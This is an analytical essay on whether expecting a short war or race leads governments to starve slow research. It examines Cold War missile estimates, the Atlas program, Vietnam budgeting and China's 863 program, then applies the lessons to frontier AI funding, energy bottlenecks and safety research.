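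The intelligence agencies' main estimates that year were higher than four. The figures below are the previous year's forecasts, as repeated in CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); the June estimate, from CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the September revision, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

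| Made in | Main estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Air Force view | Army and Navy view | Main forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | a few | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | no separate figure | 75–125 |

The main estimates for 1960 come from the CIA. In June 1961 the agencies had reasonably good evidence of only two to four missile complexes, each with several launchers, and reached their estimate of 50–100 launchers by guessing how much they had missed. The official view was still that the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

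The gap disappeared in September, after new intelligence identified the first launch sites. At the bottom of the new range, the Soviet Union could fire missiles from only "a few launchers" at its test range and one other site, perhaps Plesetsk. Ellsberg also placed the four missiles at Plesetsk, so his story may reflect this lowest estimate. The top of the range was 25 launchers, about six times Ellsberg's number. Even that would have left the Soviet Union well behind, so Ellsberg was right about the main point.

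The Air Force gave the highest figure every time. It would have operated most of the American missiles built in response, so it stood to gain from a high estimate of the threat, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complains that officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts. The June estimate did include those doubts, but mostly in footnotes and separate statements of position.

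The Soviet Union is a less clear case of an absent rival. Cabell (1961) explained in a memorandum for the president, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, that Soviet leaders could have deployed many more of their first ICBMs but chose not to because the missiles were extremely cumbersome. They put their effort into a better model instead, while they exaggerated in their propaganda what they already had. They also had 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of western Europe.

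The better ICBM did arrive. In June 1961 the CIA had forecast 200–400 launchers for mid-1964, and a later *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, put the number at 205–235 by then. The June forecast for 1964 was therefore roughly right, although the Americans had been badly wrong about 1961. They might have needed most of their missiles eventually, but they had more time than they thought. The Soviet Union may also have built so many partly because the United States had, in which case American fear helped to create the threat. The estimates can't settle this, although the September 1961 estimate predicted that Soviet plans would respond to American missile sites.

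### Replies to Belfield

Belfield accepted much of the criticism that readers posted below the essay. One reader suspected hindsight bias, arguing that a government that knows little about an enemy has to weigh the possible outcomes, which in 1942 included a Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, and had already written in the essay that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". Belfield replied that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 and 1957, and that the build-up continued even after that information arrived.

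This concession weakens the case for the word "mistake". The Manhattan Project was not a misallocation in 1942 by the standard of premise 4, since nobody could rule out a German bomb. Belfield has a stronger case about what happened after 1944 and 1961. Another reader similarly argued that people who have invested heavily in a project are slow to abandon it when the original reason for it disappears. Belfield agreed, and contrasted the American biological weapons program, which President Nixon ended, with the Soviet one, which grew because so many officials had a stake in it.

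Another objection was that two chosen cases do not establish a pattern. The essay mentioned examples of the opposite error, but they did not affect its conclusions. Belfield replied that the criticism would be correct if the essay had claimed to show which error was more common, but that it was meant as a cautionary tale to make people ask whether they are really in a race. That is a fair defence of the advice to check, which takes little effort, but it gives no reason to expect that people who check will usually find they are not in a race.

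The Soviet atomic bomb is the best example of the opposite error, underestimating a real rival. American officials thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. According to Houghton, the United States had broken up its successful wartime atomic intelligence organisation and scattered the staff among several agencies. Analysts had little information and relied on guesswork, and many thought Soviet science and industry were too backward to produce a bomb quickly. Even after the test, Americans credited the bomb to captured Germans, stolen uranium or spies, though spies had in fact helped.

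Belfield suspects that governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them, because governments are cautious and because armed forces and arms companies gain when a threat looks large. He calls this an open question. Reputation may explain these three cases better. Americans admired German science and overestimated it, then looked down on Soviet science and underestimated it. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which Houghton says forced Americans to accept that Soviet science could equal their own. The large overestimates of Soviet missiles followed. With only three cases, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

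### The trouble with studying only starved programs

A program that a government cut usually becomes famous only if someone else made it work, so a list of famous cuts will make almost every cut look like a blunder. In the worked example with odds of one in ten, someone who studied only the one long war would see that a weapon was missing, but would not count the nine short wars in which refusing to fund it saved money.

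For decades the V-2 was wrongly counted among neglected weapons projects, because Dornberger described it as starved of resources. Giving it more steel in 1940, as his account suggests Hitler should have done, would have given Germany a bigger factory for a missile that still broke up in flight. A rule of always protecting ambitious research doesn't help a government choose between a missile and radar when both need the same factories. It also leads governments to spend more on races against imaginary rivals, because fear of a foreign program makes almost any research look urgent.

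A fairer test is to examine everything one government funded or refused to fund, because collecting only mistaken crash programmes would be just as misleading as collecting only cases of neglect. For Germany, that means counting both the overfunded V-2 and the neglected work on centimetre radar.

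## The Cold War: planning for a date or for decades

The Cold War lasted more than forty years, during which the United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from the mid-1960s to 1973. American planners therefore needed one forecast for the current war and another for the rivalry with the Soviet Union. The length of the rivalry matters more for slow research. In the worked example, a weapon that took three years to develop was worth nothing in a one-year war. But suppose the rivalry continues after the war, and a year of peacetime deterrence is worth 1, a tenth as much as a year of wartime use. Five years of deterrence would then cover the weapon's cost of 5. An official who expects a war to end next summer but the rivalry to last another twenty years has no good reason to stop work on the weapon.

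Officials who plan for a date can overlook that value. If they decide that the danger will peak in four years, a weapon due in six looks useless, even if the rivalry will last much longer. Göring's deadline applied to a war already under way, whereas Cold War planners more often considered when a war might start.

### The missile that the air force dropped in 1947

In April 1946 the U.S. Army Air Forces, which became a separate air force the next year, hired the aircraft manufacturer Convair to study missiles that could carry a 5,000-pound warhead up to 5,000 miles. The contract was initially worth $1.4 million and soon grew to $1.9 million. Convair worked on a winged, jet-powered missile and a ballistic rocket, both under the project number MX-774. According to *Assured Access* (Spires, 2021), the rocket was the service's only long-range ballistic missile project.

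The money ran short within months. At the end of 1946 Truman's budget office cut $75 million from the air force's $186 million research budget, and the air force's missile budget fell from $29 million to $13 million. Convair lost the winged design and had to make one year's money last for two. On 6 May 1947 Major General Benjamin Chidlaw, who oversaw the air force's engineering, dropped the rocket as well, saying it promised no "tangible results in the next 8 to 10 years" (Gainor, 2011, *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*). Chidlaw thought all the missile projects were technically sound, but he could afford only some of them and chose those the air force could use early. The contract ended on 1 July.

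A year later the air force told a government committee that it had not wanted to support any missile project that would take more than two years to produce a usable weapon. Arnold had set the same cut-off for new aircraft in June 1940. But the United States was at peace in 1947, so an expectation that a war would end soon cannot explain the rule. The air force had little money, and its bombers could already deliver atomic bombs.

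The rule did not even produce weapons sooner. The air force kept two winged missiles, the Snark and the Navaho, because they seemed easier to develop. The Snark entered service in 1959, the same year as Atlas, the ballistic missile that grew out of MX-774. The Navaho never entered service, although its rocket engines were useful for Atlas.

### Whether the rocket could have come sooner

Historians disagree about whether prejudice or engineering held the rocket back. Edmund Beard blamed bureaucratic resistance in an air force run by people who believed in bombers. Some evidence supports this. When a Convair official went to Washington in 1947 to plead for the project, military scientists told him that some air force leaders thought vehicles without cockpits did not belong in their service.

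Gainor argues that technical problems mattered more, and that the early atomic bombs were too weak to make such a missile worthwhile. In its own report, the air force gave two reasons for stopping: the alcohol fuel in MX-774 was so weak that even a two-stage version would have flown only 1,500 miles, and nobody knew how to keep a warhead from burning up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

Accuracy was another obstacle. In November 1947 the air force wanted half of its missiles to land within 1,500 feet of the target. Map errors alone could use up most of that margin. That autumn an air force general told a presidential commission that, from 4,000 miles away, mapmakers could locate very few points in Russia to within a quarter of a mile (1,320 feet).

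The hydrogen bomb removed much of this difficulty. In November 1952 the United States tested a device 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Since the radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its power, such a weapon would cause similar destruction about eight times as far away. The test device weighed 65 tons, but by 1954 the experts were confident of making a much lighter one. The air force relaxed its accuracy requirement and gave Atlas a high priority that March. The missile first flew in 1957.

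Spires replies that the technical argument was circular, because missiles looked too difficult to deserve money, and without money nobody could solve the difficulties. Convair's experience supports this, since the company had achieved a lot with very little money. Its engineers, led by Karel Bossart, had saved weight by making the rocket's thin outer skin serve as the fuel tank. They had also designed a nose cone that separated from the body, so that only the cone had to survive the heat of re-entry. The air force let Convair fly three test rockets in 1948 with what was left of the contract. All three fell far short of their planned height of 100 miles, and two exploded, but Convair worked out why each had failed and later used many of the ideas in Atlas.

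Gainor makes a convincing case against a crash program. In March 1947 another general, Ira Eaker, told Congress that a 5,000-mile missile would take five years and $250 million a year, more than eleven times the entire missile research budget for the following year. Without a hydrogen bomb to carry, the missile would have been a poor use of that money. Spires is more convincing than Gainor about inexpensive research, since everyone agreed that re-entry was a critical problem and a few million dollars could have paid for work on it.

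In practice the air force kept part of a hedge. Jacob Neufeld (1990), an air force historian (not the Neufeld who wrote about the V-2), reports that the air force asked RAND to monitor rocket research and recommend a restart when a missile looked feasible. It also kept paying for Convair's guidance work, while the company used its own funds to study fuel tanks and re-entry. The hedge was cheap and it worked, but it depended on a private company's willingness to spend money on a project with no customer.

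The delay also did limited damage. Atlas and the first Soviet ICBM both flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959. In Gainor's view, critics who blamed Truman and Eisenhower after Sputnik were reasoning backwards from a political controversy. A continuous program might have produced an American missile a year or two earlier, but probably not before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb light enough for it to carry.

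### NSC 68 and the year of greatest danger

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made Truman's tight defence budgets harder to justify. In January 1950 he ordered a review of national security, which produced a paper called NSC 68 that April. NSC 68, drafted by a team under the State Department official Paul Nitze, called for a sharp increase in military spending. It treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger, because by then the Soviet Union might have enough atomic bombs to do crippling damage in a surprise attack.

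Truman worried about the cost and did not approve the plan at first. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, the Korean War finally led him to sign. The war began in June, China joined it in the autumn, and in December Truman approved the build-up and moved its target date up from 1954 to mid-1952.

On 23 January 1951 the air force gave Convair a new contract to study long-range missiles, even though the new deadline, eighteen months away, favoured production over research and so should have been bad for a weapon like Atlas. The first phase took six months and cost $500,000. Convair and the air force then chose the ballistic design over a winged glider because they believed engineers could solve the ballistic design's problems by the early 1960s, about ten years after the date for which the government was supposedly preparing.

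Atlas survived because defence money was suddenly plentiful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* reports that Truman had proposed a defence budget of $13 billion for the fiscal year ending June 1951, and that the final figure was $58 billion. Spires gives an intermediate figure of $25 billion, which Congress approved before China entered the war. Some of the extra money went to missile projects. The government did not have to choose between tanks for 1952 and a missile for 1962, as it would have on the budgets of 1947.

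Research spending was slower to respond than the total. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2006, Historical Tables* gives the government's spending on defence research after adjusting for inflation:

| Fiscal year | Defence research, current dollars | Defence research, dollars of 2000 | Share of all federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $762 million | $4.6 billion | 2.0% |
| 1950 | $772 million | $4.7 billion | 1.8% |
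| 1951 | $846 million | $4.9 billion | 1.9% |

Real spending on defence research rose only about 4% in the first year of the Korean War. This understates the war's effect, because the figures record money spent, and a department can take years to spend what Congress approves. The figures also show that defence research as a whole was not shrinking in 1949 and 1950, after the missile cuts, but the series begins too late to show the cuts of 1947.

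The Korean War was only one of the reasons for the change. The air force had created a separate research command early in 1950, months before the fighting started, and in December RAND reported that better engines and guidance had made long-range missiles feasible. Without the war, the case for the restart would still have been strong, but the money might have come later.

### Eisenhower's long haul

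Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and rejected preparing for one year of danger. He expected the rivalry to last for decades and wanted a level of defence that the country could afford for that long. His administration set this out in October in the policy paper NSC 162/2. NSC 162/2, as reproduced on the educational website Alpha History, calls for an economy strong enough to support American defences "over the long pull". It also recommends more scientific and technical training, which would have made little sense if the danger were to peak in 1954.

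Atlas got its high priority in Eisenhower's second year. The hydrogen bomb explains that timing better than the new policy's long horizon does, though long horizons are usually good for slow research. Earlier air force plans had assumed a much weaker atomic warhead and had scheduled the first tests of a prototype for 1963.

The same policy gave officials a reason to economise every year, and missiles were an obvious place to cut. According to the National Park Service, which looks after a former missile site, Donald Quarles, the secretary of the air force, rejected the ICBM program's operating budget in 1956 and proposed cancelling either Atlas or its alternative, Titan, as redundant. Trevor Gardner, the official who had done most to promote the missiles, left that year in protest at the cuts. In 1957 the program lost another $200 million, and in July, three months before Sputnik, the administration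 slowed missile deliveries and delayed payments to contractors.

Eisenhower's worry about the economy had a serious argument behind it. In January 1949 Brigadier General Donald Putt, an air force research officer, warned that an adversary could win by provoking the United States into spending more than its economy could bear. Money wasted in the fourth year of a forty-year rivalry is a real loss. But this argument applies to any expensive project in any year, so it doesn't help decide which ones to keep. Quarles thought a second missile was wasteful, while Gardner saw it as insurance against the failure of the first.

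Truman's government revived the ICBM program while planning for 1952. Eisenhower's government, which was planning decades ahead, funded the program generously in 1954 but restricted its funding in 1956 and 1957. The money available and the state of the technology explain these decisions better than either planning horizon.

### The budget that ended the Vietnam War on paper

The American government did plan for a short war in Vietnam. The fiscal 1967 defence budget, which Robert McNamara prepared as secretary of defence, assumed that the fighting would end by the end of June 1967. In January 1966, according to Time's *Cutting the Butter*, President Lyndon Johnson put the cost of the war for that year at $10.5 billion, up from $4.8 billion the year before.

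The estimate was far too low. In December Johnson announced that the government would need another $9 billion to $10 billion for the same year, which almost doubled the cost of the war. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* records a larger request of $14.7 billion in new spending authority, which can cover orders that the government will pay for in later years.

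McNamara did not believe his own assumption. In his memoir, *In Retrospect*, he describes recommending around the start of 1966 that the United States increase its force in Vietnam from 179,000 to 368,000 by the end of the year. He warned that even this would probably not tightly limit what the enemy could do. If he had expected to win in eighteen months, he would have been more hopeful. The Pentagon nevertheless kept assuming until 1968 that the war would end by June.

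Budgeting to an end date has a legitimate purpose, which is to stop the armed forces from ordering years of ammunition for a war that may end sooner. It also let the administration avoid telling Congress the war's likely cost. Premise 1 is therefore true of the budget but not of what McNamara believed.

### How the war squeezed research

The assumption that the war would end in June 1967 gave officials no direct reason to cut slow research, since the rivalry with the Soviet Union would have continued and there would have been more money for research afterwards. Any harm would have come indirectly, through crowding out. Because the budget left out much of the war's cost, the Pentagon repeatedly had to find money in a hurry, and research was easier to postpone than ammunition.

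There is some evidence that this happened. Time's *McNamara's Legacy*, published in the spring of 1968, reported that the war had forced the Pentagon to skimp on research for three years. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, said that if the trend continued, the country's technological position "soon would be crippled". Foster was in a good position to know, but he was also defending his budget to a Congress that wanted cuts. He added that American weapons were still strong because of earlier research, so the effects of skimping would take years to appear.

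The new weapons that officials were arguing about at the time are another way to check. Three of them, a bomber, an ICBM and a missile defence system, were already unsettled at Johnson's meeting in December 1966. Time described the state of the arguments in 1968:

| Proposed weapon | The argument in 1968 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New bomber | Foster wanted to improve the old bombers first | The B-1 first flew in December 1974 |
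| Larger ICBM force | Foster thought the American lead was big enough | Minuteman missiles with several warheads each entered service in 1970 |
| Missile defence | Some in Congress wanted to drop it, others to strengthen it | A treaty with the Soviet Union limited it in 1972 |
| F-111B naval fighter | A Senate committee removed all its funds | The navy turned to the F-14, which first flew in December 1970 |
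| Faster nuclear submarine | Foster wanted more study | The first of a new class entered service in 1976 |

Most of these disputes were about whether the United States needed the weapon or whether the design was any good. Foster argued for delay in three of the five cases. Other F-111s had trouble in Vietnam, but the F-111B, the navy's version, was in difficulty for other reasons. Vietnam may have slowed some of this work, but throughout the war the government kept developing weapons for the wider rivalry, including multiple warheads, one of the most important strategic weapons of the period.

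Other pressures on research were growing at the same time. Members of Congress were demanding $6 billion in spending cuts in return for a tax increase, and Time expected about half to come from defence. The Senate had already cut $660 million, or about 3%, from a bill of some $22 billion for developing and buying weapons. These cuts were partly an effect of the war, since Johnson needed the tax in large part because of the war's cost. American consumer prices also rose by about a third between 1965 and 1972, so a laboratory whose budget stayed the same in dollars would have lost roughly a quarter of its purchasing power.

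Détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet Union, then reduced demand for some weapons. The clearest example is the 1972 treaty on missile defence, in which the two governments agreed to limit a technology that both could have kept developing. Most American troops had left Vietnam by then, so the cost of the fighting explains a cut in 1972 much less well than one in 1967.

Vietnam comes closest of the Cold War cases to the original claim, because it combined an official assumption of a short war with a squeeze on research. The evidence that the assumption caused the squeeze is weak. It rests mainly on the timing and on Foster's complaint, and Foster blamed the war itself rather than the assumption about when it would end. Given an honest forecast, Congress might have raised taxes earlier, which would have protected research, but it might equally have cut research sooner to pay for the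 war. The reasons for cancelling MX-774 are much better documented, but they had nothing to do with a short war.

### China's preparations for an early war

China under Mao Zedong tests a different expectation, because its leaders feared that a major war, possibly nuclear, would begin soon. From 1964 they built factories deep in the interior, at great expense, so that industry could survive an American or Soviet attack. Fighting on the Soviet border in 1969 made the danger seem closer.

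Mao's government continued slow research even though it thought it had only a few years before a war. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Its satellite program is an even better example, since a satellite would have done little to defend Chinese cities. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2024) reports that China first hoped to launch one by October 1959, but paused the project in January of that year so its researchers could gain experience with small research rockets. The project restarted in 1965, as the war preparations were growing, and a rocket based on a long-range missile put the satellite into orbit in April 1970.

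China's leaders had good reasons to make these exceptions. A nuclear missile might deter the war they feared, so it could be valuable even if it was not ready when the danger first appeared. The satellite could share rockets with the missile program. Civilian science did much worse, but a more direct cause was the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval Mao began in 1966. It closed universities and sent many scholars to work on farms, for reasons that had little to do with a forecast of war.

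### Deng's forecast and the 863 program

By the mid-1980s the forecast had changed. In June 1985 Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told senior commanders that a world war was unlikely for a considerable time, and announced a cut of a million people from the armed forces. In March 1986, four scientists wrote to him proposing that China invest in strategically important technology. Deng endorsed the idea and asked government departments to begin planning, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. The program began that November and was named 863, after the year and month of the letter.

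The program was designed for a long peace. It covered seven fields, including biology, space, lasers and new materials. Few of these offered much the army could have used by 1990. The government ran the program through three successive five-year plans, and CERNET's *High and New Technology* (2001) describes it as China's first medium- and long-term plan to combine military and civilian production.

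The order of events fits the idea that a forecast of peace led to long-term research, but the published explanations give other reasons. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* attributes the proposal to a worldwide technological revolution and the resulting competition. China Daily's account emphasises the fear of falling further behind other space powers. The United States had announced a large missile defence research program in 1983, and western Europe had started a joint technology program in 1985, so the scientists had recent foreign examples to worry about. They could have written the same letter even if Deng had still expected a war.

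The government's interest in science also predated the forecast. It had adopted a national plan for science and technology in 1978 and announced a reform of its research system in the spring of 1985, shortly before Deng spoke to the commanders. The easing fear of war could still have had an influence, because Chinese leaders had been growing less worried for several years before Deng said so in public. Official histories also tend to focus on the scientists' initiative and Deng's vision, and could easily omit a military judgment that made the decision easier.

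The forecast probably made it easier to spend money on work that would take fifteen years, and a smaller army left more money for everything else. Foreign competition and the wish to modernise the economy explain why Deng chose to spend it on high technology. To show that the forecast caused the program, a historian would need a record from 1986 of officials giving the lower risk of war as a reason to approve it, or evidence that they had earlier turned down a similar proposal because they thought a war was near.

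## Whether the wartime cases apply to frontier AI

Cold War planners needed two forecasts, one for the war they were fighting and one for the rivalry behind it. A government deciding about frontier AI in 2026 also needs to forecast when AI will become far more capable than it is now, which nobody knows. Whether today's governments are in a position like that of governments in the 1940s (premise 5) depends partly on which of these three forecasts they get wrong.

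### Three clocks

Applying the wartime cases to frontier AI involves estimating how long a current war will last, how long the United States and China will go on competing for power, and how soon far more capable AI will arrive. The managers of the Manhattan Project had two such estimates to make, and Ord credits them with accurately judging both how long the war would last and when each part of the bomb would be ready.

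Misjudging how long a war will last can distort the power supply that AI depends on. Suppose a country imports its gas, and a war interrupts the supply. Ministers expect peace by spring, so they approve gas-fired power for new data centres and postpone a wind farm. If the war lasts five years, the data centres run on expensive gas throughout. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports that the war in the Middle East similarly disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. The title of a later IEA release, *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), adds that the scale of the change will depend on how long the shock lasts.

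The expected length of the rivalry matters more for chip plants and universities. A government that expects the rivalry to end by 2030 will buy chips it can use next year and cut doctoral places. If the rivalry lasts until 2050, those chips will be obsolete for most of that time, and the country will be short of people who can design better ones.

A government that overestimates how long AI progress will take risks preparing too late. If it expects far more capable AI in the 2040s, it has little reason to fund methods for testing and controlling it now. If such AI arrives in 2029, the government will not have time to develop them.

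Göring's order is an odd example to cite in arguing for more government spending on frontier AI. In the popular account, he cut slow research because he expected the war to end soon. A government that expects the AI race to end soon has a reason to spend more on frontier models, and is tempted to cut funding for chip plants, university places and slow safety research. A government that neglects frontier AI is more likely to think the race will last for decades.

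### What takes months and what takes years

AI companies can release new models in quick succession, but the work behind a release can take much longer. OpenAI released both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. It also says that an earlier model, GPT-4o, was the foundation for three later models that reason at length before answering. So a company may need two years to develop a new foundation but only months for each model it builds on top.

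AI also does some of this research itself. OpenAI's researchers give research tasks to agents, which are AI systems that work through a task without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

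These percentages are hard to interpret because researchers choose which work to give to agents. If they mostly choose work they expect an agent to manage, 46% overstates what agents can do across all research. If they gave agents harder work as the agents improved, the rise since March understates the progress.

Other things that AI depends on are much slower:

| Item | Rough lead time |
|---|---|
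| Improved version of an existing model | Months |
| New foundation model | About 2 years |
| Advanced chip plant | 4 to 5 years |
| Doctoral training for a researcher | About 5 years |
| Safety method, from first demonstration to wide use | About 5 years |
| New transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |

The chip plant figure comes from TSMC's first Arizona factory, which the Taiwanese chipmaker announced in May 2020 and brought into volume production in late 2024. The transmission line figure is a 2025 IEA estimate. The safety method figure is based on one example, training a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated this method in 2017, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It made models more helpful and less offensive but does not make them reliably safe, so a method that does may take longer.

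Electricity is the best-documented bottleneck. The IEA's annual outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on what governments do (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) summarises the outlook as showing that power grids, rather than AI chips, are the real bottleneck.

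Morales also reports that companies plan 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running continuously at full power, those sites would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 90% of the growth that the IEA projects for all data centres. Other data centres are growing too, so if the IEA's projection is right, all 93 sites are unlikely to be running at full power by 2030. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA likewise expects companies not to build everything they have planned.

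Governments could remove some of the delay. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. In the terms used for the wartime cases, a data centre waiting for a line nobody has had time to build suffers from incapacity, while one waiting because of a rule officials could change is closer to starvation, even though no minister has cut a budget.

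Companies also find ways round the queue. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that some American developers are generating power from gas on site, and that orders for gas turbines to supply data centres rose 70% in 2025. According to the IEA, the capacity of AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Companies can therefore add computing power without waiting eight years for a transmission line, though the alternatives have their own shortages, including transformers and memory chips.

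### One fast item and one slow one

The rule from the worked example, which weighs the chance of being ready in time against the cost, also applies when the uncertainty is about how soon AI will advance. Suppose far more capable AI will arrive in three years with probability *q*, and otherwise in ten. A government can fund a team that tests new models for dangerous abilities. The team costs 5 units, is ready within a year, and is worth 10 units whether that AI arrives in three years or ten. The expected gain is 5 units for any *q*, so officials can approve the team without agreeing on a forecast.

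The government can also spend 5 on research into a new safety method that would take five years to develop. The method is worth 20 if it is ready before the more capable AI arrives and nothing if it is late. The expected gain is 20(1 − *q*) − 5, which is positive if *q* is below 0.75. At *q* = 0.6 the gain is 8 − 5 = 3, so the research is worth funding. But an official who plans only for the most likely arrival date will cancel it, because the method would be ready two years after that date. The minister who cancelled the three-year weapon made the same error when he ignored the chance of a long war.

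Agents could change the answer by shortening the research. If they cut the method's lead time from five years to under three, it would be ready by either date and the expected gain would be 15. OpenAI's uneven results make that hard to count on, because any step that agents can't do would still limit how quickly the method could be developed.

A transmission line is also slow to build, but it is a much less risky investment than the safety method. If more capable AI arrives before the line is finished, factories and electric vehicles will still use the electricity, just as some wartime research was still useful after the war.

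### What OpenAI and its sceptics expect

Choosing a value for *q* is difficult because forecasts differ widely. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. This was too cautious, since AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. In early September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research, and said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, but it implies that the company thinks the date is achievable.

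OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a similar view of the direction. Around the release of GPT-5.5, he called progress so far surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. The Decoder contrasts his view with that of a growing number of researchers who consider the large laboratories' language-model approach a dead end and want new designs. They give no date for real intelligence because they think the present approach will not lead to it at all.

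OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, but it still underestimated progress in 2026. The mathematical results are evidence against the sceptical view that language models could only repeat what people had already written. They don't refute the claim that the approach will eventually stall, because a method can achieve a lot before stalling. A government that takes both sides seriously should therefore put some weight on 2028 and some on a date well after 2040.

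At a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, Ord also noticed that people used the word "conservative" in opposite senses. AI researchers meant assuming that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety experts meant assuming that it would be faster, because that was the dangerous case. The physicists Fermi and Szilard had the same disagreement in 1939. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen and take precautions. An official who asks for a conservative AI timeline could therefore get 2028 or 2045, depending on whom they ask.

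### Private money and civilian uses

The clearest difference from the wartime cases is that companies pay for most frontier AI. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to rise another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Ord puts the cost of the whole American bomb program at about $30 billion in 2016 prices, or roughly $40 billion today, so the five companies spent about ten times as much in 2025, though some of that money went to things other than AI. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that data centre spending will be $1 trillion in 2026 and more than twice that in 2028.

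The companies also spend heavily on AI for their own researchers. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

Private money has partly offset government cuts before. Heinkel paid for much of its jet work itself, and Convair continued its missile research after the air force dropped it in 1947. But both companies hoped to sell to the state eventually, so the state could still deprive them of revenue by refusing to buy. AI companies have millions of other customers, so if a government withheld all its own money from frontier AI, they would still release new models, perhaps a little later.

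Premise 5 therefore fails for the models themselves, at least in its original form. It is more plausible for related work that companies have little reason to fund. A company gains only part of the benefit from a safety method that its rivals can copy, and almost none from inspectors who might delay its products. It also may not train the officials a government needs to use AI well. A government that expects the race to end soon could underfund all of this work, much as Göring's order threatened slow research.

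Private funding brings its own risk, because it lasts only as long as investors are willing to wait for profits. If they lose patience in 2028, spending could collapse while the rivalry between the United States and China continues, and the government would have to decide quickly whether to replace the lost money. A country without a leading AI company is more exposed because it depends on foreigners for the most expensive part of the work, as Britain did after it handed most of its atomic bomb work to the United States.

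Civilian uses explain why AI companies invest so much in frontier models. A ballistic missile was valuable to the state that built it almost entirely for war or deterrence, whereas a frontier model that writes software or answers customers is useful in peacetime from the day of its release. A mistake about how long a war will last therefore rarely changes whether developing the model is worthwhile. It can still affect narrower decisions, such as whether to spend six months adapting a model to a particular battlefield.

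The same civilian market makes it harder to keep a lead. Ord estimates that even if an AI developer were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but was only about a year behind with the hydrogen bomb. Ord acknowledges that Soviet intelligence may have been unusually effective because it could recruit from a large communist movement in the West. Still, if leaks are nearly this fast, a large public effort would gain a lead of a year or two at most. A developer could not put off safety work until it was ahead, because its lead would be too short to do the work.

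### When speed is part of the danger

The funding rule has so far counted delay only as a loss. That is reasonable for a torpedo, because a navy that gets it a year late goes without it for a year, but it may be wrong for AI. In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research, and at almost the same time Pachocki published a warning about the dangers of that acceleration. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. His warning is hard to dismiss because he was asking for limits on his own company's work.

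The rule can allow for this by subtracting the expected harm from going faster, as it would have to for the American bomb and missiles. Suppose that a program brings more capable AI forward by a year, which is worth 10, but raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point because people have less time to find faults. If the catastrophe would do 1,000 worth of harm, the expected harm is 10, which cancels the benefit. The program would be clearly worthwhile if the rise were only a tenth of a point, but a rise of five points would make the expected harm five times the benefit. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether a government is spending too little.

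"Underinvestment" is also ambiguous when applied to AI, because a government can spend too much on making AI more capable while spending too little on making it safe. A comparison with Göring based only on total spending would not show the shortfall in safety.

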